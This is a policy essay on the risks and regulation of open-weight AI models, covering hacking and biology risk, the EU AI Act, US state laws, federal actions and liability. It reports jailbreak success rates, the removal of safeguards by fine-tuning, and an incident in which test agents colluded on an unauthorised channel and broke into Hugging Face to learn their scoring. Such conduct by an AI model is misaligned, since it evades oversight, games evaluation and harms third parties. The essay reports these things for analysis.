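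It's also unclear whether the gap is closing. For hacking, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July figure was a smaller gap. AISI's follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concludes that the gap has broadly held since then. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Open models seem to be keeping pace with closed models rather than catching up, but both have become much more capable in 2026.

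### What a short gap means for release

Supporters of release can argue that publishing a model adds little risk when closed models have had the same capabilities for months, and that a restriction would gain only a short delay. Those who want more oversight argue that if open models stay four to seven months behind, then by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable as the best closed models of December 2026 and run it without safeguards. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

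The case for release is weaker than it seems because it assumes that attackers can get the same help from closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattack tools (exploits) by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's new open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had strong abilities of the same kind. Most criminals had never had access to Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 gave them almost as much new help as if Mythos Preview had not existed.

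Fasano and colleagues also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and benefits if customers and governments distrust open models. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, likewise reported that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open models. An open release adds less risk where a determined user can persuade a closed model to help, as Cisco's researchers did with several chatbots.

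A delay of a few months can also be useful. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders can start repairing such flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that governments can no longer reserve powerful hacking abilities for well-meaning users. That may be true of any particular ability once an open model has it, but it doesn't settle how much warning defenders will get before open models gain the next one.

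### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds flaws in software, so the effect of an open release on security depends on which group uses it better and faster.

Kapoor and colleagues gave several reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage over attackers. Defenders have better access to their own systems, can scan software before attackers do, and can use models to watch for signs of a break-in. They can also build several layers of protection, so that one flaw does not expose everything. But defenders have to deal with every usable flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

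Speed may be the greater problem. Developers of open-source software often publish the code of a security fix before the updated program reaches users. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack people still running the old version. This used to take considerable skill. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on this task in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, using published fixes for the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

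Lambert describes one result, a website that could take files from a visitor's computer without any further click. An attacker would still have to attract victims to the site and make use of the files, which is a fair reason not to read too much into a laboratory demonstration. But models can help with those steps too. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that private AI agents could speed up many tasks at once. In Saxe's scenario, criminals use machines that no AI company can monitor to run teams of hacking agents, which they supervise as the agents break into networks, stay there and spread.

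Defenders can ship updates faster, or publish fixes and updates together, to close the gap that Ament and colleagues exploited. Each repaired flaw also stays repaired, so the world might be safer after models have examined all important software than it was before. The danger is during the transition, and is probably worst for organisations that install updates late, such as small hospitals and local governments. A staged release like Z.AI's, which gave security partners GLM-5.3 before everyone else, can shorten the transition only if the partners have enough time to act.

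On balance, the evidence no longer supports Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding of low marginal risk, at least for the most capable open models. Attackers can now get help with whole exploits, cheaply and in private. It is harder to say whether this has made the internet less safe overall, because defenders use these models too.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an incident that illustrates how open models can serve defence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

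Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself against an attack by an American company's closed models, as The Next Web recounts in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

A company in this position has good reasons to want an open model. Its staff must examine malicious code and trace how the intruder moved through the network, and their questions can look like an attacker's. Kapoor and colleagues had already pointed out how hard it is for a closed service to tell legitimate security work from misuse. A service that misclassifies the work may refuse to help in an emergency. The company may also not want to send passwords and internal records to an outside company during a break-in. It can avoid both problems by running an open model on its own machines.

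The incident is nevertheless weak evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers, because it shows only that one such model was useful to one defender with unusually skilled staff. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI disagree about which side benefits more. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 had refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. That willingness is equally useful to incident responders and intruders.

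The break-in happened without any release of weights, so a baseline that assigns no risk to keeping a model closed is wrong.

### Attack and defence in biology

The arguments about hacking don't carry over to biological weapons. A software company that learns of a flaw can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and manufacture. A model that speeds up vaccine design shortens only part of that work, so giving everyone the same model is less likely to help defenders keep up.

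Attackers also face physical obstacles. They must obtain materials, grow and handle dangerous organisms, and avoid harming themselves. Written instructions replace only some of the necessary skill. In two early studies from 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues, who cite both studies, add that information may not be the main barrier and that later steps may be better places to intervene.

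Those studies covered models that are now more than two years old. Today's models can do much more than retrieve facts, and their help is most likely to matter in practical work, such as explaining why an experiment failed. The Next Web, citing SaferAI, reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. Anyone with the weights can remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, so its knowledge and practical ability matter more than how often it refuses.

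None of this shows how much more likely a successful attack has become. To find out, researchers would need to compare how well people do realistic laboratory work with and without the model, using harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. The group with the model would need a version that doesn't refuse requests. To estimate marginal risk, researchers should also include a group with access to the closed models and older open models that a real attacker could use.

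An open release probably raises the chance of biological misuse much less than the chance of hacking, but biological misuse could do much more damage. A very small increase in the chance of a pandemic could outweigh a large increase in the number of ordinary cyberattacks. That is a reason to test open models for biological abilities with particular care, and to judge the two risks separately, since a model could be acceptable to publish on one count and unacceptable on the other.

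### The record of misuse

If open models were already causing a great deal of harm, one might expect to see it, as one does with images. Kapoor and colleagues describe how people used open image models to create vast numbers of fake sexual pictures, with clear harm to real victims.

There is much less public evidence about language models. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found criminals advertising tools that supposedly located security flaws automatically, but could not tell whether these used open models. In autumn 2026, more than a month after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed. Lambert wrote that even an accidental release of Mythos would have left the world "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden collapse.

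The wave of critical vulnerabilities in October, which affected GitLab among others, came after that judgement, as did a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Lambert largely stood by the judgement but admitted to being "nervous about it" and said that "fine" may understate the turbulence ahead. Lambert acknowledges being a commentator on AI models rather than a security specialist. The vulnerability disclosures alone don't show that open models were involved.

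The record of misuse is also skewed toward closed models, because their developers can see misuse happen and may publish reports. Saxe draws on two such reports from Anthropic, about criminals and spies using Claude. Nobody can monitor private copies of GLM-5.3 in the same way. A higher count of reported cases for closed models therefore doesn't show that they cause more harm.

Even a complete absence of rare disasters would be weak evidence that open releases had been harmless. Suppose open models doubled the yearly chance of a major biological attack, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The chance of getting through ten years without one would fall only from about 99% to 98%, so ten quiet years would be likely either way. For common crimes such as fraud and ransomware, the absence of a visible increase would be much more informative.

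### The American government's advice of 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, examined these questions at President Biden's request. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for emerging risks but not restrict those then available. The agency also stressed the models' benefits for small companies, researchers and nonprofits.

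NTIA left open the possibility of later restrictions. It wanted the government to collect evidence, develop indicators for particular risks with thresholds that would signal a need to change policy, and act if the evidence justified it, whether by restricting access to a model or in some other way. NTIA left the thresholds to be set later, so there is no fixed standard for judging the events of the past two years.

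Part of the programme is under way. CAISI, which belongs to the same department, now tests leading Chinese open-weight models and publishes the results. Its tests and those of AISI and Epoch AI show hacking abilities well beyond any in the evidence NTIA reviewed. An open model that can build working exploits for about $1,000 each is the sort of change monitoring should detect, and is reason enough to reconsider the advice. It is less clear whether it justifies restrictions, because nobody has measured how much additional damage attackers have done with open models, or how much defenders have prevented with them. In biology, the evidence that would justify a change is still mostly missing, and the way to get it would be through the realistic laboratory comparisons.

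NTIA's advice was also limited to the systems of its time. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable open-weight models, a week earlier. A government that cites the advice today to support releasing a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro is relying on a judgement about much weaker models.

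## What current law asks of open and closed developers

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States wrote rules for advanced AI models without waiting for better evidence on marginal risk. None of the main laws places extra duties on developers for publishing a model's weights. The EU excuses some open-source developers from paperwork, and the American state laws treat open and closed models alike. But several duties depend on the developer still controlling its model after release, so open developers cannot fully perform them.

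The EU's AI Act applies to any company that makes a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) available in the EU, wherever the company is based and whether it sells access or offers a download. All these developers have some basic duties, and developers of the most capable models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk", have more. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only models above 10^26 FLOP of training compute. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

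| Duty | EU: all general-purpose models | EU: systemic-risk models | California and New York: frontier models | Position of an open developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Technical documentation; information for companies building on the model; copyright policy; summary of training data | The same, plus a safety report to the AI Office | Public report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | Excused from the first two EU duties if the licence is free and the model has no systemic risk; must meet the rest |
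| Testing | No safety tests | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Developers choose their own assessments and disclose them | Must meet |
| Incident reporting | None | Without undue delay | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Must meet, but may never hear of incidents on private copies |
| Weight security | None | Until the developer publishes the weights | Large developers describe their protections | Must meet before release |
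| Monitoring after release | None | Required | Only through incident reporting | Can watch public sources; cannot watch private copies |
| Withdrawal | Commission can request it | Commission can request it | Fines for breaking the law | Can stop distribution; cannot recall copies |

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Some of the detail on systemic-risk models comes from a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the act.

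### The EU's exemption for open-source models

Article 53 of the AI Act sets four basic disclosure duties. The technical documentation must describe how the developer trained and tested the model and give the test results, and regulators can ask to see it. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, provided it publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

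Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) justify the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth and that publishing a model already makes it transparent. Published weights don't reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so the copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory. The transparency argument also seems weak for safety testing, because publishing a model reveals its architecture but not which dangerous abilities the developer tested for or what it found.

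A licence fails the Commission's test if it limits use to research, forbids redistribution, requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 fails on the last ground because large companies that resell access need a separate agreement. The licence also requires very successful products to display the model's name, which would probably pass because the Commission allows developers to require credit.

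Unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, the Commission's test doesn't require developers to release their training code. The Initiative also requires that anyone be able to use the system for any purpose, while the Commission lets a developer forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly single out particular users. A developer could therefore ban weapons research in its licence and keep the exemption, but could lose it by charging large companies. The licence test protects free commercial use and has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

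Developers can also lose the exemption through indirect forms of payment. The Commission counts it as payment if users must buy a support contract, or if the model is available only through the developer's own website and that site charges users or shows them advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also forfeits the exemption unless it serves only the model's security. Developers may still sell optional extras, such as technical support or a premium version, if the free model works without them. Moonshot's paid service would therefore not disqualify K3 by itself, because anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere.

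A developer that loses the exemption has to write more documents and perhaps appoint a representative, but it can still publish the weights. The exemption does not apply to developers of systemic-risk models, who must meet every duty whatever their licence.

### Which models cross the threshold

Under the act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

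For most language models, a common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Producing the model's output takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes out below the threshold:

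6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Its developer would have to train it on about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. A company that published the smaller model under a free licence would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Meta has to meet all the duties for the larger model, but has until 2 August 2027 because it released the model before the rules began to apply.

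A model's total parameter count can be a poor guide to its training compute, because the formula counts only the parameters used for each token, and many recent models use only some of theirs. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than the 70-billion-parameter model above.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold or add tests based on capability. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* (July 2026). A threshold that is too low hurts open-source developers in two ways, because crossing it brings new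 duties and ends their exemption from the old ones.

### Systemic-risk duties before release

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. It applies equally to open and closed models. Signing the code is the simplest way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must show it in other ways and can expect more questions from the AI Office. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta, then a leading developer of open-weight models, had declined to sign.

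Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer must carry out a full risk assessment before release. It must also send the AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and compares the model with its safeguards to the model at its full capability. If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead, and may have to withhold the model.

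One requirement in the code applies to all developers but is much harder for open developers to meet. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning well enough for the way the developer plans to distribute the model. A company that publishes the weights must rely on safeguards built into them, and trained refusals, as described earlier, are easy to remove.

Suppose two developers find the same dangerous biological knowledge in their models. The one with a hosted service might satisfy the code by filtering requests and vetting customers. The one planning to release its weights would probably need to retrain the model on filtered data or hold back the weights. The code suggests staged access as one option, in which the developer first offers the model to vetted users without releasing the weights. The EU has no special rule against dangerous open-weight models,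 but a strict reading of its general rule could block an open release while allowing a closed one with the same capabilities. A lenient reading would allow both. Much depends on how the AI Office judges safeguards that an attacker can remove.

### Systemic-risk duties after release

The code's security commitment ends when a developer publishes the weights, since there is nothing left to steal. It also exempts any model less capable than one already available for download, on the marginal-risk reasoning that a thief would gain little by stealing it. A strong open release can therefore end closed competitors' duty to protect their weaker models.

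The duty to monitor continues after release. The code gives examples of monitoring that don't depend on hosting the model, such as collecting feedback, taking incident reports from users, paying people who find flaws, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. Developers must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An open developer can partly meet this requirement by publishing the weights.

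*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that the code allows for the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models by instead encouraging safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves regulators knowing less about open models once they are in use.

### The Commission's enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine would be three-quarters of a year's revenue, though the Commission can set a lower figure. ComplexDiscovery notes that the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July postponed the Act's main rules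 for high-risk systems but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged.

The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also lets companies that build products on someone else's model report suspected breaches by the model's developer. This may be especially useful for open-weight models, because these companies see how a model behaves in practice when its developer does not.

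Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a requested measure.

An open developer can only partly comply with a request to withdraw a model, because it cannot recall private copies. It is unclear how the Commission would treat a company that had done everything in its power while its model stayed in circulation. Fining the company for failing to do the impossible would be unfair and would in effect penalize it for publishing the weights at all, but accepting its efforts as sufficient would leave the danger in place. The Commission can avoid this problem only by acting before release, and the code's safety report gives it a chance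 to do so.

### California and New York

Neither state has an exemption like the EU's for open-source models. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and some duties fall only on companies whose revenue is also above a set level. Llama 3.1 405B is well below the compute threshold. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

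The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a draft federal bill that borrows much from them. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, describing the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use and the assessment of its risks. Large developers must also publish and annually review a safety framework that explains how they judge catastrophic risks, protect their weights and decide whether to release a model. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeated violations.

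California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but the laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The public can report incidents too, which helps somewhat with open-weight models because a victim or security researcher may know about an attack that the developer missed.

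An open developer can comply with all of this. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they manage risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies the means to check. Outsiders can check some claims about an open-weight model more easily, because they can test it without the developer's permission. But claims about misuse are easier to check for a closed model, because its developer has records of use and an open developer has almost none.

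The state laws require little of any developer. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that a company can satisfy California's SB 53 with documents that cover every required topic but reveal very little. Bullock's example is Elon Musk's xAI, whose framework describes its safety practices briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as a federal agency could. Illinois has since enacted a similar law that adds outside audits, which the AI company pays for.

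### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

Federal policy changed direction in spring 2026. Until then, according to Bullock, the Trump administration had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a closed model that most people could not use. The announcement prompted senior officials to speak of balancing innovation and safety, and they even considered compulsory licensing of frontier models, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

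President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

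Participation is voluntary. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or permits for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model, and this wording is broad enough to cover publishing weights. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a system through this order, because it relies on no statute that would permit one.

The order doesn't mention open-weight models, and its definition of a covered model depends only on hacking ability. In principle, an open developer could give the government early access and publish the weights later. MacCarthy complains that the review leaves out open-weight models in practice. This is hard to check, because the administration finalised the details in August but did not publish them. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models were covered among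 the things the public did not know. The order's tests also leave out biology, the field in which an irreversible release could do the most damage.

### The withdrawal of two closed models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used different powers, those over exports, to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 open to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). The directive formally barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, and they were offline for 18 days.

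Most of what is publicly known about the reasons for the directive comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the directive gave no specific details and that the government seemed worried about a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company found that other public models could do this without a jailbreak. Anthropic had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, AISI and others, and nobody had found a jailbreak that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities.

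Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a general jailbreak for its safeguards, and planned to detect attacks and shut them down. It kept customers' data for 30 days to do this. The company also supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

Outside critics also focused on the process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed threshold, and reported that the jailbreak had apparently come from Amazon. Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

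OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is not truly voluntary, because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The think tank is left-leaning and often criticizes Trump, but it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who told CNBC in mid-July that the administration was now deciding which companies got early access to new models. A White House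 official denied that the government approves releases.

### Whether open models face more scrutiny

The laws described here don't place open models under more scrutiny than closed ones, even though nobody can recall published weights. The toughest federal action of 2026 was against a closed model.

The Commerce Department's apparent reason for acting against Fable 5 would also rule out any open-weight model of similar ability, since an open-weight model's refusals are even easier to get around. Yet Moonshot went ahead with Kimi K3 despite the poor safeguards that American and British officials had found, and in November it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI judged comparable to Mythos 5 in hacking. Anyone can now download a model with roughly the ability that the government had restricted five months earlier.

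These cases differ in more than the form of release. K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, so officials may have been reacting to capability rather than to how the models were released. By the time K3.1 Pro appeared, Anthropic's models had long been back online and their abilities were no longer new. Washington also has less power over Moonshot because it is a Chinese company. American officials have threatened Moonshot with sanctions over claims that it copied a US model, not for publishing weights. It is unknown how officials would treat an American company that wanted to publish a model far ahead of every existing open one, especially while the administration's review framework remains secret.

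Open developers do have the harder task in two respects. Under the EU's code, a developer that wants to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model has to show that the safeguards are adequate even though it won't be maintaining them after release. The restrictions on DeepSeek's models in US government systems also affect an open-weight developer, although Congress acted out of concern about China.

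Closed models may attract more government action partly because action against them works. Officials took Fable 5 offline with a single letter, which they could not have done with K3 after 27 July. The number of interventions is therefore a poor guide to which kind of model officials consider more dangerous. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

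## Who answers for a model after others have modified it

European and state rules require developers to test, report and disclose, but mostly leave open who compensates victims when a model causes harm. Open-weight models make this question harder because several unconnected parties may have contributed to the harm.

In a hypothetical case, a company publishes the weights of a powerful model. A hobbyist fine-tunes it for a few hundred dollars until it stops refusing requests, then uploads the altered copy to a hosting site. A criminal downloads that copy and uses it to break into a hospital group's networks, forcing the hospitals to close for three weeks. Patients die, and the losses come to $1.2 billion.

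The criminal is liable under any rule, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The victims will therefore turn to the hobbyist, the hosting site and above all the developer, which probably has the most money. The rule that applies determines what they can recover.

| Party | Negligence | Strict liability for the developer | Responsibility follows control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pays if it was careless in releasing the model | Pays however careful it was | Pays for bad decisions about training, testing and release |
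| Hobbyist | Pays if careless in sharing the altered copy | Negligence rules still apply | Pays for removing the safeguards |
| Hosting site | Probably pays nothing unless it ignored a known danger | Negligence rules still apply | Pays for failures in its own checks and labels |
| Criminal | Pays, if caught and solvent | Pays, if caught and solvent | Pays, if caught and solvent |

### Negligence

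Negligence is the ordinary American rule for accidental harm, and it can apply to AI without a new law. Victims must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused their loss.

Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. In its modern form, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

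B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it would reduce the chance of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the developer could have given security teams the model two months early, at a cost of $5 million, and that this would have cut the chance of the hospital attack by half a percentage point. The expected saving is 0.005 × $1.2 billion = $6 million, so skipping the delay was negligent. If the delay would have cut the chance by only 0.3 points, the saving falls to $3.6 million and the developer owes nothing.

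A company can be held liable for skipping a precaution even if other companies skip it too. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. The same reasoning could apply to open-weight developers, hardly any of whom have published tests of deliberately altered versions of their models.

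The developer could argue that the criminal's deliberate act breaks the chain of responsibility. Courts often accept this argument, but not when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked such an act, and developers know that people strip the safeguards from popular open-weight models. Causation is a better defence, and it applies the marginal-risk argument to a single past attack. If the criminal would have done the same damage with a rival's model, the release made no difference and the victims may lose.

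The hobbyist may also have been negligent but can't pay $1.2 billion. The hosting site might invoke Section 230, a US statute that protects websites from most liability for what their users post, though it is unclear whether that includes model weights.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, victims have to prove causation but not carelessness. American courts apply it to a few activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting. In an Alaskan case from 1978, thieves broke into an explosives store and blew it up to hide the theft. The state's supreme court ruled that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable for the damage to nearby property, even though the thieves had caused the explosion on purpose. A similar rule would make the developer pay for the hospital attack.

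The comparison has a weakness, because the companies were still storing the explosives when thieves took them. Courts have generally refused to hold gun makers strictly liable for shootings on this theory, reasoning that the danger comes from using guns, not selling them. A developer that has published its weights looks more like the gun maker, so victims would probably need a new statute to hold it strictly liable.

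### Responsibility follows control

The founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites, proposes another principle in *Responsibility follows control*, on the blog dri.es: each party should answer for the decisions it could make. A developer decides how to train and test a model and whether to publish it. A hosting site decides which files to check and what to tell users about where the files came from. A company that builds a product on the model decides what data and tools the model can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. The essay compares this with drink-driving laws, which limit how much drivers may drink and, in many states, make a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

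In the hospital case, most of the blame would fall on the criminal and the hobbyist. That seems fair, but the victims would recover little, because those two have the least money. The developer would still bear some of the blame under the principle, since it alone decided to publish the weights. Two people could agree on the principle and still divide the $1.2 billion very differently.

The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, holds software makers strictly liable for defects that injure people or damage their property. But anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as the maker of the modified version. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who substantially modifies a model and shares it for free might therefore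 replace the developer as the maker of that version, yet owe no compensation under the directive.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 wanted a federal counter-bill under which courts would presume that the user is responsible for misuse, as one of them describes in the newsletter From the New World. A user who could show that the model itself had failed could shift some or all of that responsibility to the developer. An anonymous hacker will not come to court to make that argument, so the hospitals could be left with a claim only against someone they cannot find.

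### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, the bill required a developer to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified copies would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

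Supporters of open models objected to SB 1047's shutdown duty and to the responsibility it gave developers for modified copies. Early drafts did not clearly exclude copies outside the developer's control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on models that might disappear, and that no developer could predict every use of its model. Another complaint was that the bill regulated models rather than applications. The harm a model does depends heavily on what people build with it. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), by a researcher who helped invent a method of fine-tuning language models, stresses the distinction between ChatGPT, which is an application, and GPT-4o, which was the model inside it.

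After several amendments, the final version of the bill limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights would have had to switch off only its own servers. Lawmakers also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with the more familiar duty of reasonable care, and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred.

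Another amendment set the point at which someone who modified a model became its responsible developer. Lawmakers first put it at a quarter of the original training compute, and finally at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost of more than $10 million. Below that, the original developer remained responsible. By the formula used earlier, fine-tuning a model of 400 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes

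6 × (400 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6) = 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP

which is about 40,000 times less than the threshold. The threshold spared small companies that adapt other people's models, but it also meant that the developer in the hospital case would have had to answer for the hobbyist's copy. Removing safeguards takes hardly any computing power, so a compute threshold will almost never make the person who does it responsible.

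Nobel and colleagues' claim that no open-weight frontier developer could have complied with the final text seems too strong. Reasonable care does not require a guarantee, so a developer could have published a model's weights if tests showed that the model gave no serious help with a critical harm even with its safeguards removed. The claim is more convincing for a model that did give such help. Nobody in 2024 had safeguards that survived determined fine-tuning, so reasonable care might have meant keeping the weights private.

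Others thought the bill too lenient. Under an earlier draft, a developer that reasonably but wrongly concluded that its model lacked dangerous capabilities would not have broken the law. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI argued that developers should instead pay for the harm their systems cause, even when nobody can prove that a specific danger was foreseeable, because developers understand the risks best.

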